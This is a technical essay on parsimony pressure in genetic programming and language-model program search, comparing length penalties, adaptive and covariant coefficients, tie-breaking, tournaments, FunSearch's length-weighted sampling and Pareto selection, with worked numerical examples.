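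The programs T and U suggest how one coefficient can produce both outcomes. At $c = 0.5$, a run that finds only U stays with the constant T. A run that happens to find a 30-node program passing 50 tests switches to it, because that program scores 35 and T scores 29.5. Soule and Foster also found that the relationship between size and performance within a population measures the penalty's effect and partly indicates whether that population will succeed or fail.

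A well-chosen constant weight can still work well. According to the notes for ECJ, a toolkit for evolutionary computation, a linear penalty performed best in the developers' tests but might need careful tuning. A weight of 32 seemed to work well on many of their problems, but that number depends on the scale of their scores.

### A coefficient that follows the error

Zhang and Mühlenbein (1995), in *Balancing Accuracy and Parsimony in Genetic Programming*, recalculated the coefficient in every generation. Their search minimises error plus a size penalty, and the coefficient in generation $g$ is

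$$\alpha(g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N^2}\cdot\dfrac{E_{\text{best}}(g-1)}{\hat C_{\text{best}}(g)} & \text{if } E_{\text{best}}(g-1) > \varepsilon \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{N^2}\cdot\dfrac{1}{E_{\text{best}}(g-1)\,\hat C_{\text{best}}(g)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of the previous generation's best program, $\hat C_{\text{best}}$ is an estimate of the best program's size, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the designer is willing to accept.

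The search first looks for a program that works and then starts to shorten it. Suppose there are 100 examples, the best program has 50 nodes, the target error is 0.05, and error is the fraction of examples a program gets wrong. While the best error is 0.4, fixing one example offsets the penalty for 12,500 extra nodes, so size hardly matters. When the best error falls to 0.04, just below the target, fixing one example offsets only 200 extra nodes, and at 0.01 only 50.

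This protects early programs such as U, but the strong pressure never starts if the search never reaches the target $\varepsilon$. An error of exactly zero makes the second formula infinite, so an implementation needs a minimum value for the error.

### Deriving a coefficient that holds size constant

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, calculate the coefficient from the population itself. Their derivation suits fitness-proportional selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. In a population of $n$ programs with mean score $\bar f$, program $i$ has probability $f_i/(n\bar f)$ of being the parent, so the expected size of a parent is

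$$\sum_i \ell_i \frac{f_i}{n \bar f} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f) + \bar\ell\,\bar f}{\bar f} = \bar\ell + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}.$$

Symmetric crossover leaves mean size unchanged on average, so the expected change in mean size from one generation to the next is $\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)/\bar f$. Programs grow when larger ones tend to score higher. Replacing $f$ with $f - c\ell$ turns the expected change into

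$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f) - c\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f - c\,\bar\ell},$$

which is zero when

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}.$$

Consider three programs with 10, 20 and 30 nodes and scores of 4, 5 and 9. The mean size is 20 and the mean score is 6. The covariance of size and score is 50/3 and the variance of size is 200/3, so $c$ is 0.25. Without a penalty, the expected size rises by $(50/3)/6$, to about 22.8. With the penalty, the scores become 1.5, 0 and 1.5, so the parent is equally likely to have 10 or 30 nodes, and the expected size stays at 20.

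The formula for $c$ also gives the slope of the least-squares line that predicts score from size. Here the line predicts scores of 3.5, 6 and 8.5 for the programs with 10, 20 and 30 nodes. The 10-node and 30-node programs each score 0.5 above their prediction, and the 20-node program scores 1 below. The penalty therefore favours programs that score well for their size, so a program that scores 4 can be as likely a parent as one that scores 9. The expected original score of a parent is 6.5, compared with 6.8 without the penalty.

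For a population of just two programs, the slope is exactly the value of $c$ at which their penalized scores are equal. It is about 0.21 for T and U, and 0.0125 for A and B. The right constant for one of those stages is therefore wrong for the other by a factor of about 17. Recalculating $c$ lowers the penalty per node as extra nodes start to improve the score less. It also handles linear rescaling, because multiplying every score by 100 multiplies $c$ by 100.

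The same algebra can steer the mean towards a chosen size $M$ in the next generation, using

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f) - (M-\bar\ell)\,\bar f}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell) - (M-\bar\ell)\,\bar\ell}.$$

For a mean of 21 in the three-program example, $c$ is about 0.229. Poli and McPhee kept average program size close to the target even when the target changed during a run. Their 500-generation runs on a problem in which a program must pick out one of four input bits included a fixed target of 150 nodes, a target that rose by one node per generation, and one that moved up and down between 100 and 200.

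The formula holds mean length constant rather than making programs small. If larger programs score worse, the covariance and $c$ are both negative, so the formula rewards length, which keeps the mean from falling. A designer who only wants to prevent growth can set negative values of $c$ to zero.

HeuristicLab's *CovariantParsimonyPressure.cs*, a source file from an optimisation toolkit, generalises the penalty to $c\,\ell^k$, with $c = \operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)/\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,\ell^k)$. A larger $k$ penalises very long programs more steeply. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) adjusts program size using the correlation between training and validation scores across the population. The method shrinks programs when the correlation indicates overfitting and otherwise lets them grow.

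### When the derivation stops applying

Many systems instead use tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and keeps the best. For example, three programs might have sizes 10, 20 and 60 and scores 2, 6 and 10. The covariant coefficient is then 1/7, which holds the expected size at 30 under proportional selection. In tournaments of two, drawn with replacement, the expected size rises to 32.2 with this penalty and to 41.1 without it. The coefficient therefore still limits growth under tournament selection, but no longer keeps the expected size constant.

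Proportional selection also needs non-negative scores, and subtracting a penalty can make some scores negative. Adding the same constant to every score fixes this without disturbing the balance, but replacing negative scores with zero disturbs it. Even when every condition holds, the formula controls only the expected size, so actual sizes in a small population can still drift.

The most important assumption is that edits leave mean size unchanged on average. The derivation uses Price's theorem, which, as Frank (2012) explains, divides evolutionary change into a component from selection and a component from differences between parents and their offspring. Symmetric crossover makes the second component zero for mean size. If each edit instead adds $d$ nodes on average, whatever the parent, mean size grows by $d$ nodes per generation even when selection has no net effect on size.

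Language-model edits probably don't meet this condition. Van Stein and colleagues found that models tended to write more complex code with repeated prompting, which suggests that $d$ is often positive. It is easy to measure, because the search can record the size of every parent and child. To cancel the growth, the designer aims for a parent size $d$ nodes below the current mean, which gives

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f) + d\,\bar f}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell) + d\,\bar\ell}.$$

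With $d = 1$ in the first three-program example, $c$ rises to about 0.26. The smallest program now has the highest penalised score despite having the lowest original score, and the middle program's penalised score is negative. Selection can offset a model's tendency to write longer code, but only by favouring better programs less strongly. Asking the model for shorter edits might reduce this trade-off.

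The growth may also depend on the penalty. FunSearch prompts give the model a series of programs, ordered from worse to better, to continue. If penalised scores determine the order, the later examples will tend to be shorter for the same performance, and the model may continue that trend too. This would help the designer, but $d$ would then change with $c$, and the formula treats $d$ as fixed.

A small archive makes the calculated coefficient noisy. With ten programs and no real relationship between size and score, the estimated correlation will typically be about a third away from zero. The coefficient could then be substantial, and either positive or negative, by chance. A constant coefficient, or an average over many iterations, is probably safer for a search that keeps only a few programs.

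### Penalising long programs at random

Riccardo Poli's *A Simple but Theoretically-Motivated Method to Control Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2003) describes the Tarpeian method, which gives a score of zero to a random share of the offspring that are longer than average. All other offspring keep their original scores, so there is no need to set a fixed penalty per unit of length. The share controls how strongly the method resists growth, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change that strength.

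In a large population with equal numbers of the programs that have sizes 10, 20 and 30 and scores 4, 5 and 9, zeroing five in nine of the longest programs reduces their average score from 9 to 4. The expected size of a parent is then

$$\frac{4\cdot10 + 5\cdot20 + 4\cdot30}{4+5+4} = 20,$$

so the mean stays constant. The expected original score of a parent is 5.9, slightly below the population's average of 6, whereas the covariant penalty gave 6.5. Part of that gap arises because subtracting a penalty lowers every score, which makes proportional selection more sensitive to the differences that remain.

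The method saves time because the search never runs the programs whose scores it sets to zero. It saves a lot when evaluating a program takes hours on a simulator, but less when most of the time goes to generating the program with a language model. The search can also discard a record-breaking program, because it never measures how good the program is. A large population usually contains similar programs, but a search that produces one candidate at a time may not produce a similar one again.

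The share needs tuning, as the penalty coefficient does. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) sets the method's parameters during the run so that mean program size stays constant or follows a schedule.

### Hard size limits

A hard limit rejects every candidate above a threshold size and applies no length penalty to the rest. The usual rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50% to 200%. For an estimate of 40 nodes, that gives a limit between 60 and 120, which keeps A and rejects B. If the limit is below the true minimum, the problem becomes unsolvable, and the search results don't directly show that the limit is the reason.

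When a child program exceeded the size limit, many early systems put a copy of its parent into the next generation instead. Parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so they are copied most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Giving the oversized child a score of zero, or trying the edit again, avoids the extra copies. The type of limit also affects the shape of the programs. Limits on the depth of the syntax tree lead to bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while limits on node count lead to long, stringy ones.

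Some systems use a dynamic limit, which starts low and rises when a larger program beats the best so far. In experiments, dynamic depth limits produced significantly smaller trees than a fixed limit and matched its scores, but the results depended heavily on whether the limit applied to depth or size.

A fixed limit doesn't favour a 40-node program over a 119-node one with the same score, but a small penalty can. If every program has between 1 and 120 nodes, two programs differ by at most 119 nodes. When the score is the number of tests passed, any positive coefficient below 1/119 keeps the difference in penalty below one test. At $c = 0.008$, for example, a program that passes more tests always ranks higher, and size matters only between programs that pass the same number.

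### Length in recent language-model searches

Some recent systems leave length out of the score even when their designers want readable programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) evolves programs that control simulated systems, including a lunar lander, and scores each one by its average reward over several episodes. Programs that crash or take invalid actions get the minimum score. The paper reports lines of code alongside reward, but the count doesn't affect which programs survive.

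*DiSciPLE* (2025) searches for interpretable programs that explain scientific data. It scores programs by the task metric alone and simplifies them in a separate step. This avoids having to decide how much accuracy an extra line of code must add, and it lets the search keep a long program that might later lead to a better one.

Neither design provides a coefficient to copy or compares runs with and without a length penalty. Someone adding a penalty to a similar system has to rely mainly on evidence from genetic programming, where the edits behave differently. A cautious first experiment would start with a coefficient too small for the penalty to outweigh a single test, record how much each edit changes program size, and raise the coefficient only if programs keep growing.

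## Using size only to break ties or to bias sampling

A very small length penalty only decides between programs with equal scores, so a designer can drop the penalty and simply choose the shorter program when scores tie. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) describes a selection method that uses size to choose the smaller of two program trees only when their scores, or the ranks of their scores, are equal. The name refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.

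In a tournament, the smallest of the programs tied for the highest score wins. The expressions `x + x` and `(x + x) + (x - x) * (7 * x + 4)` both pass all their tests, so `x + x`, which has only 3 nodes, now beats the longer one whenever both are in the same tournament.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so the rescalings that upset a fixed penalty change none of its decisions.

The tie-breaking rule also never accepts a lower score to save size. If program A passes 90 tests with 40 nodes and program B passes 92 with 200, B wins, and it would still win with 20,000 nodes. Programs therefore keep growing when growth brings even tiny improvements. In two experiments, Luke and Panait found that the rule reduced tree size while keeping good scores, particularly when combined with a limit on tree depth. The combination makes sense because the limit stops growth that tie-breaking allows.

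### Ties between programs that behave differently

Two programs can have the same total score but behave quite differently. Suppose the task is to report whether an odd number of five input bits are 1, and the score is the number of correct answers over all 32 inputs. Any program that ignores one of the bits scores exactly 16. Flipping the ignored bit changes the right answer but not the program's output, so the program gets exactly one input right in each pair that differs only in that bit.

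A program that correctly computes the parity of four bits therefore ties with a constant, although it is close to a solution. If size breaks ties in total score, the constant wins because it is smaller. This is a milder form of the collapse that a high length penalty causes, and it happens even though tie-breaking has no penalty coefficient.

The problem is more extreme for formal proofs. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so all failed attempts tie and the rule selects the shortest, which may be an empty proof. Valid proofs also tie, so once the search has found one, the rule selects the shortest valid proof, which is useful. Tie-breaking should therefore start only after a valid proof exists, or the search needs some measure of partial progress.

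### Creating ties with buckets

Lexicographic parsimony pressure has almost no effect when scores rarely tie, which is true of many scores. If the score is the total radius of a set of packed circles, two different programs will usually get scores that differ somewhere in the decimals. Rounding error can even give different scores to programs that are mathematically the same, since `0.1 + 0.2` in Python gives 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3.

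Bucketing creates ties by treating programs with similar ranks as equal. Direct bucketing sorts the population by score and divides it into a chosen number of buckets of about the same size. Ratio bucketing puts a chosen fraction of the population, starting with the worst programs, into the first bucket, then the same fraction of what remains into the next, and so on, so the buckets of better programs are smaller. Both methods put programs with the same score in the same bucket.

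Here is how the two divide eight programs that score 20, 40, 41, 60, 61, 80, 94 and 95.

| Method | Worst bucket | Second | Third | Best bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, four buckets | 20, 40 | 41, 60 | 61, 80 | 94, 95 |
| Ratio, one half | 20, 40, 41, 60 | 61, 80 | 94 | 95 |

With direct bucketing, a program that scores 94 can beat a larger one that scores 95, which is probably what the designer wants. But a program that scores 41 can also beat a larger one that scores 60 if both are in the same bucket, while size makes no difference between programs that score 40 and 41 if they are in different buckets. How much score the search gives up for a smaller program depends on where the bucket boundaries happen to fall.

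Ratio bucketing puts the best programs in separate buckets, so the top program can't lose to a shorter one that scores slightly worse. It favors short programs more strongly among low scorers, where a constant that scores 20 beats a 30-node program that scores 60. This hurts the search if the larger program could have led to a better one.

The number of buckets, or the fraction, is a new setting that controls how much size counts relative to score, much as a penalty coefficient does. With one bucket the search selects only on size, and with enough buckets to separate every score it returns to plain tie-breaking. The setting keeps its meaning when the score is rescaled. Rounding the score is simpler when the designer knows which differences are too small to matter, but the rounding step, like a coefficient, depends on the score's units.

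### Ties on every test case

A stricter definition of a tie avoids the parity problem. Lexicase selection, a method from genetic programming, compares programs one test case at a time instead of by total score. To choose a parent, it puts the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. It then filters the survivors on the second case, and continues until one program remains or the cases run out. If several programs remain, they have the same result on every case, and the original method picks one at random.

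de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Lexi2*, replaced that random choice with a preference for the smallest. The four-bit parity program and the constant no longer tie, because they are right on different inputs, so size can't decide between them.

They tested the method with grammatical evolution, which stores each program as a sequence of integers and uses a grammar to turn it into code. Two of the four problems were Boolean functions. One was five-bit parity, and the other was an 11-bit multiplexer, in which three bits select which of the other eight to output. The other two problems were classification tasks, one rating cars and one reading digits from a seven-segment display in which each segment has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each setting had 30 runs of 200 generations. The table gives averages at the end of the runs, with the number of tree nodes as the tie-breaker. The error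 rates for the classification tasks come from data that the search did not use.

| Problem | Nodes, lexicase | Nodes, Lexi2 | Error, lexicase | Error, Lexi2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-bit multiplexer | 454 | 55 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 5-bit parity | 539 | 345 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Car rating | 850 | 744 | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Noisy digits | 343 | 245 | 34.9% | 31.2% |

The effect of breaking ties by size depends mostly on how often ties occur. On the car problem, about 90% of selections ended with a single program before size was considered, and the node count fell by only 12%, which was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several settings at once. On the digits, ordinary lexicase made about 40% of its choices at random, so more ties could be broken by size.

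The multiplexer result, an eightfold reduction, probably has a different explanation. Once the population contains several perfect programs, they all pass every test case, so every selection ends in a tie. Selection in the remaining generations then depends almost entirely on size. Lexi2 solved the multiplexer in 29 of 30 runs, so most runs reached that stage. It solved parity in only 9, and the reduction there was much smaller.

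De Lima and colleagues also report better scores on two problems, the digits and the multiplexer. The improvement on the digits holds up under the stricter test for three of the six tie-breakers they tried, including node count, but the improvement on the multiplexer holds up for none of them. It is safer to conclude that tie-breaking made programs smaller without a detectable loss of accuracy. Tie-breaking reduced the variety of programs on the multiplexer, but variety was about the same or slightly higher on the other problems.

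The choice of size measure mattered too. On parity, breaking ties by tree depth produced programs averaging 449 nodes, compared with 345 for node count. Using depth didn't even produce the shallowest trees, perhaps because many programs of different sizes have the same depth, which leaves them tied.

Lexi2 still rarely affects selection when results are continuous numbers, because programs seldom tie exactly. De Lima and colleagues suggest counting programs within a threshold of the target as successful, as one variant of lexicase does, and choosing the smallest of them. The threshold would be another setting to tune, much like a bucket width. They also recommend reducing computation by first grouping programs with identical results on all cases and keeping only the smallest from each group.

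### A second tournament on size

In *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure*, also from 2002, Luke and Panait let size affect selection even when scores differ, without combining size and score in one formula. Their double tournament runs two ordinary tournaments on score, and the two winners meet in a final. The smaller finalist wins with probability $D/2$, where $D$ ranges from 1 (a coin toss) to 2 (the smaller program always wins).

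Take the constant T and the first useful program U, which passes more tests but is larger and lost to T under a length penalty of 0.5 per node. Suppose T makes up 90% of the population and U the rest, and each first-round tournament draws seven programs. U wins a first-round tournament unless all seven draws are T, so it reaches a given place in the final with probability $1-0.9^7$, or about 0.52. Both finalists are U with probability 0.27. One of each meets with probability 0.50, and U then wins 30% of the time. In total, U supplies about 42% of the parents:

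$$0.27 + 0.30 \times 0.50 \approx 0.42.$$

Selection on score alone would have given 52%. U therefore spreads a little more slowly than it otherwise would, but it does spread.

By the same arithmetic, the size preference can be weak. If A and B each make up half the population, B wins nearly every first-round tournament of seven and supplies 99% of the parents, although A is a fifth of its size. With first-round tournaments of two, B supplies 67.5%. The pressure on size therefore depends on the number of programs in each first-round tournament as well as on $D$, and "the smaller finalist wins 70% of the time" can be misleading about its strength. How much smaller a program is makes no difference in the final, so saving one node counts as much as saving a thousand.

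A related method, the proportional tournament, picks the winner by size in a fixed share of tournaments and by score in the rest. The share has to be small, because in a tournament on size a constant beats every larger program, however badly the constant scores. Luke and Panait found that both methods limited program size while the best score of the run stayed good, with or without a depth limit.

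Their larger comparison, from 2006, added nine bloat-control methods to a depth limit and measured tree size and the best score of the run on four standard problems: the artificial ant, the 11-bit multiplexer, five-bit parity and symbolic regression. How well each method did depended on the problem, and the researchers hadn't expected the one that did best across all four. It may have been the linear length penalty, which won in tests by the developers of ECJ, a toolkit that Luke started. The main reasons to use tie-breaking and tournaments are therefore that they are easier to set up and keep working when the units change. A designer who is able to tune a coefficient may get smaller programs from the penalty.

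### How FunSearch favours short programs

FunSearch appears to have introduced the idea to language-model search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a database that stores every valid program and repeatedly picks two to show the model. Length affects only which programs are picked.

The database groups programs into clusters that share a signature, the list of scores on each input. Lexi2 uses the same strict kind of tie. FunSearch picks a cluster, favouring higher scores, and then picks a program within it, favouring shorter ones. Length plays no part until the cluster is chosen, so a program can't make up for a lower score by being short.

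A softmax turns the clusters' scores into probabilities of being chosen. A cluster with score $s$ gets a weight of $\exp(s/T_{\text{cluster}})$, where the temperature $T_{\text{cluster}}$ controls how strongly higher scores are favoured. The temperature starts at 0.1, falls towards zero over 30,000 programs, and then returns to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen.

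Within a cluster, a program of length $L_i$ characters gets a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max}\,T}\right),$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster, and $T$ is a second temperature, set to 1. For programs of 200, 400 and 800 characters, the fractions are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The weights are 1, 0.78 and 0.47, which give probabilities of about 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21.

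The formula in the paper is slightly different and, taken literally, favors longer programs. It negates each length before dividing by the largest value. That value is −200, from the shortest program, so the division reverses the order and gives the 800-character program a probability of 0.84. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* repeats the formula with a temperature of 1, under a heading that says shorter programs get higher probability.

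The formula printed in the FunSearch paper evidently contains a notation error. CodePDE's *program_database.py*, which is adapted from DeepMind's released database and keeps its copyright notice, normalises the positive lengths before negating them, with the temperature set to 1. Anyone who implements FunSearch from the paper alone would build a system that prefers long programs.

| Length in characters | Code, $T=1$ | Code, $T=0.1$ | Printed formula, $T=1$ |
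|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 800 | 0.21 | below 0.01 | 0.84 |

At the default temperature, the preference for shorter programs is mild. The fraction in the exponent is always below 1, so no program is more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as another in its cluster. In the example, the chosen program averages about 395 characters, compared with 467 for a purely random choice. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the average to about 215, and the shortest program is almost always chosen.

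The preference for short programs also weakens when a cluster contains many long ones. One short program among 99 very long ones has less than a 3% chance of being picked. A single very long program also weakens the preference among the others, because the formula divides by the longest length. If the 800-character program had 8,000 characters instead, the 200-character program would be only 1.03 times as likely to be picked as the 400-character one, down from 1.28. Dividing by the median length would make the preference less sensitive to a single outlier.

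How often the rule applies depends on the scores. When the only input is one dimension of the cap set problem (finding many points with no three on a line), every program that builds a set of 512 points lands in the same cluster. In bin packing, where each test instance is a separate input, two programs share a cluster only if they use the same number of bins on every instance. Adding instances makes the score more reliable but also makes ties rarer, which weakens the preference for shorter programs even if no setting changes.

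FunSearch also doesn't use length to choose its final answer. It replaces its recorded best program only when a new one scores higher, so an equally good but shorter program found later doesn't displace it. Every four hours, the system also clears the weaker half of its islands, the separate populations it evolves in parallel, and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. If programs on that island tie for best, it uses the older one. A designer who wants a short result can search the top cluster for its shortest member at the end of the run, which takes almost no computation.

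CodePDE, a later system that uses a language model to write solvers for partial differential equations, kept the rule. The rule may have little effect there, because a solver's score is naturally a numerical error, and two different solvers will rarely have identical errors on every test. Other systems use length differently, for instance by keeping archives sorted by code length.

### Does FunSearch find simple programs?

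The sampler prefers short code, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim more broadly that FunSearch implicitly encourages concise programs and "in a loose sense" looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate them. They believe this bias is key to how well the system scales to large problems. The discovered programs are often short. For example, a program of only a couple of lines matches the best known results in five dimensions for a problem about cycle graphs. But length sampling is only one of several features of the system that could produce short programs.

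Most of the reduction in description length comes from searching for programs instead of listing solutions. One of FunSearch's results is a set of 237,984 vectors, each with 24 coordinates that can take three values. Writing the set out takes about 9 million bits. FunSearch instead evolves a function that gives each vector a priority, and a fixed loop adds vectors in that order whenever the rules allow. A priority function of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits, and even a bloated one of 10,000 characters would take 80,000, less than a hundredth of the list. In the cap set search, the starting function returns zero for every vector, and the loop still builds a valid set from it. So the sets have short descriptions from the first iteration, before length sampling has had any effect.

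The loop is part of what the paper calls the skeleton, the code that people write and the search does not change. The skeleton handles the routine work, which keeps the evolved function short. People can also add their own discoveries to it. After noticing a symmetry in one discovered function, the researchers rewrote the skeleton so that later searches considered only symmetric sets, and this led to the set of 237,984 vectors. Some of the simplicity of that result therefore came from the researchers.

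Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that a language model trained on human code tends to write loops and conditions that look like human code, unlike genetic programming. They also compared the model with random mutations, which plateaued well short of the full result even after more than 50 million programs. That comparison measured the size of the sets, not the length of the programs, so it supports using a language model but provides little evidence about simplicity.

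The strongest evidence for some kind of simplicity bias is the symmetry of the solutions. Three of five runs on one problem found a complete set of vectors, and all three sets were symmetric. Fewer than 1% of complete sets are, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that a symmetric set takes less information to specify. But a function that loops over the coordinates and treats them alike tends to produce symmetric sets, so a language model writing ordinary loops might have found them without any preference for short code.

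The problems themselves may also favour short answers. In his 2024 talk, Romera-Paredes described the language model's role as generating concise code, "say, < 100 lines". Researchers who choose problems to suit that role will tend to get short programs whatever sampling rule they use.

An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and run the system again, could separate these effects. The supplement reports four, but none removes length sampling alone. They remove the skeleton, the evolution of prompts, the separate islands, and the showing of two programs to the model at once. Removing evolution removes both length sampling and selection by score. The full system found the complete set in two of five runs, the version that showed one program at a time found it in one of five, and the other three ablated versions never found it. All four comparisons record set size but not program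 length.

The missing experiment would replace the length-weighted choice within a cluster with a uniform one, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the scores and lengths of the final programs. The supplement estimates that one run of two million samples costs $800 to $1,400, so five runs of each version would cost about $8,000 to $14,000. Until someone does this, it is plausible that the system as a whole favours simple solutions, but how much length sampling contributes is unknown. Its contribution is probably small, because it can make one program at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another that ties with it.

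One of the supplement's own examples shows why shorter isn't always easier to understand. After FunSearch found a priority function that built a complete set $A$ of 12-coordinate vectors, the researchers wanted to know how it worked, and evolved it further with the score

$$s(A) = |A| - 10^{-6}\, s_I(A),$$

where $s_I(A)$ counts the vectors that the function ranks highly but the loop has to reject. There are only $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible vectors, so the subtracted amount is always less than 1 and can't outweigh a single vector in the set. In effect, this is a tie-breaker written as a penalty, with a stand-in for interpretability where size would usually be. The new function has nine conditions where the old one had four, and the researchers found that the longer version showed more clearly which coordinates belonged together. That helped them notice the symmetry behind their later results.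 Both functions build the complete set, so a tie-breaker based on length would have chosen the shorter one.

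## Keeping several trade-offs between correctness and size

A penalty coefficient, a bucket width and a tournament on size all fix in advance how much score a smaller program is worth. A search can instead treat size and error as separate objectives and keep a range of programs that balance them differently. Someone still has to choose one of those programs, but can compare them at the end of the run before deciding.

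### Dominance and the Pareto front

A program dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. In an example with five programs, error is the fraction of test cases that a program gets wrong.

| Size in nodes | Error | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | none |
| 7 | 0.12 | none |
| 15 | 0.10 | none |
| 22 | 0.10 | the 15-node program |
| 41 | 0.02 | none |

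The 15-node program dominates the 22-node one because it is smaller and has the same error. In every other pair, the smaller program has the higher error, so neither dominates the other. The Pareto front consists of the four programs that no other program dominates.

Like tie-breaking, dominance depends only on the order of the values, so counting errors per thousand cases or taking logarithms doesn't change the front. Measuring size in characters instead of nodes can change it, because the order may be different.

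A length penalty picks the program with the lowest value of error plus $c$ times size, and some programs on the front aren't picked at any value of $c$. Here the penalty picks the 41-node program when $c$ is below about 0.0029, the 7-node program when $c$ is between that and 0.07, and the 3-node program when $c$ is above 0.07. It never picks the 15-node program, because no value of $c$ makes that program beat both the 7-node and 41-node programs. The 15-node program has 0.02 less error than the 7-node program but 8 more nodes, so it beats the 7-node program only when $c$ is below 0.0025. It has 26 fewer nodes than the 41-node program but 0.08 more error, so it beats the 41-node program only when $c$ is above 0.0031.

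On a graph of error against size, the straight line from the 7-node program to the 41-node program passes size 15 at an error of about 0.096. The 15-node program sits just above the line, at 0.10. A weighted sum can select a program only where a straight line can touch the front from below, so it never selects the 15-node program. Someone who tries a hundred coefficients will see the winner jump from 41 nodes to 7 and may wrongly conclude that the search found nothing useful in between.

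Changing the shape of the penalty can recover the 15-node program. With a penalty of 0.00008 times the square of the size, it has the lowest total, at 0.118, compared with 0.124 for the 7-node program and 0.154 for the 41-node one. On another set of programs, the squared penalty would miss some trade-offs too.

A more general fix is to score each program by its largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum, which lets every program on the front win for some choice of weights. *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* (2019) used this approach, named after Chebyshev, in an algorithm that splits the search into many single-score problems with different weights. If size and error are each scaled from 0 (the best value on the front) to 1 (the worst), the 15-node program is at 0.32 on size and 0.21 on error. With weights of 0.3 for size and 0.7 for error, its largest weighted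 shortfall is 0.15. The 7-node program has 0.18, the 41-node program has 0.30 and the 3-node program has 0.70, so the 15-node program wins.

### One selection algorithm, step by step

Pareto selection avoids weights altogether. Three groups independently proposed it as a remedy for bloat in 2001. Bleuler, Bader and Zitzler, in *Reducing Bloat in GP with Multiple Objectives*, explain and test one of these methods, a variant of the Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm, or SPEA. Alongside the ordinary population, it keeps an archive of all the non-dominated programs found so far. It also uses a looser relation than dominance. A program weakly dominates another if it is no worse on either objective, so every program weakly dominates itself and any exact equal. In each generation, the algorithm does the following:

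1. It puts the archive and the population together.
2. It gives each program $i$ a strength $S(i)$, the number of programs that $i$ weakly dominates.
3. It gives each program a fitness $F(i)$, the sum of the strengths of all the programs that weakly dominate $i$. Lower is better.
4. It chooses parents by tournaments on $F$, then applies crossover and mutation as usual.
5. It adds any new non-dominated programs to the archive and removes those that they dominate.

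For the five programs above, the values are:

| Size in nodes | Strength $S$ | Fitness $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 41 | 1 | 1 |

The 22-node program has the worst fitness because the 15-node program dominates it. The 15-node program is on the front, but its fitness is worse than that of the other three programs there because it dominates the 22-node program. The formula therefore steers the search towards less crowded parts of the front.

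Crowding matters most when a population contains many copies of the same program. Each of $k$ identical copies weakly dominates all $k$, so each has a strength of at least $k$ and a fitness of at least $k^2$. Each of a hundred copies of a constant would have a fitness of at least 10,000, while a lone program elsewhere on the front would have a fitness of 1. NSGA-II, the other widely used algorithm, has a similar effect. It sorts programs into successive fronts and prefers those with more space around them on their own front.

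Bleuler and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives on five-bit parity. They ran each method 100 times, with 4,000 programs and 200 generations per run. The sizes below are the number of edges in the tree, averaged over the final population and then over the runs.

| Method | Runs that solved the problem | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
| Depth limit only | 84% | 643 |
| Size counts only for programs that are already correct | 84% | 170 |
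| Zhang and Mühlenbein's adaptive coefficient | 99% | 87 |
| Constant coefficient | 100% | 52 |
| Pareto selection | 99% | 22 |

The smallest correct program found in each Pareto run had 21.1 edges on average. Bleuler and colleagues believe the smallest possible has 17, and 22 of the runs found one that size. Pareto selection's advantage grew on harder versions of the problem. With seven inputs, it succeeded in 22 of 31 runs, compared with 10 for the constant penalty and none for the depth limit alone. With nine inputs and 500 generations, it succeeded in 17 of 31 runs, compared with 4 for the constant penalty.

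The comparison slightly favors Pareto selection over the penalty. The researchers tried four penalty coefficients in preliminary tests, apparently on the five-input problem, and used the best one from then on. A coefficient tuned for nine inputs might have done better. Parity also suits Pareto selection because it keeps the front small. Errors are whole numbers, and a one-node program already gets half the 32 cases right, so the front can hold at most 17 combinations of size and error. With a continuous error, it could hold hundreds.

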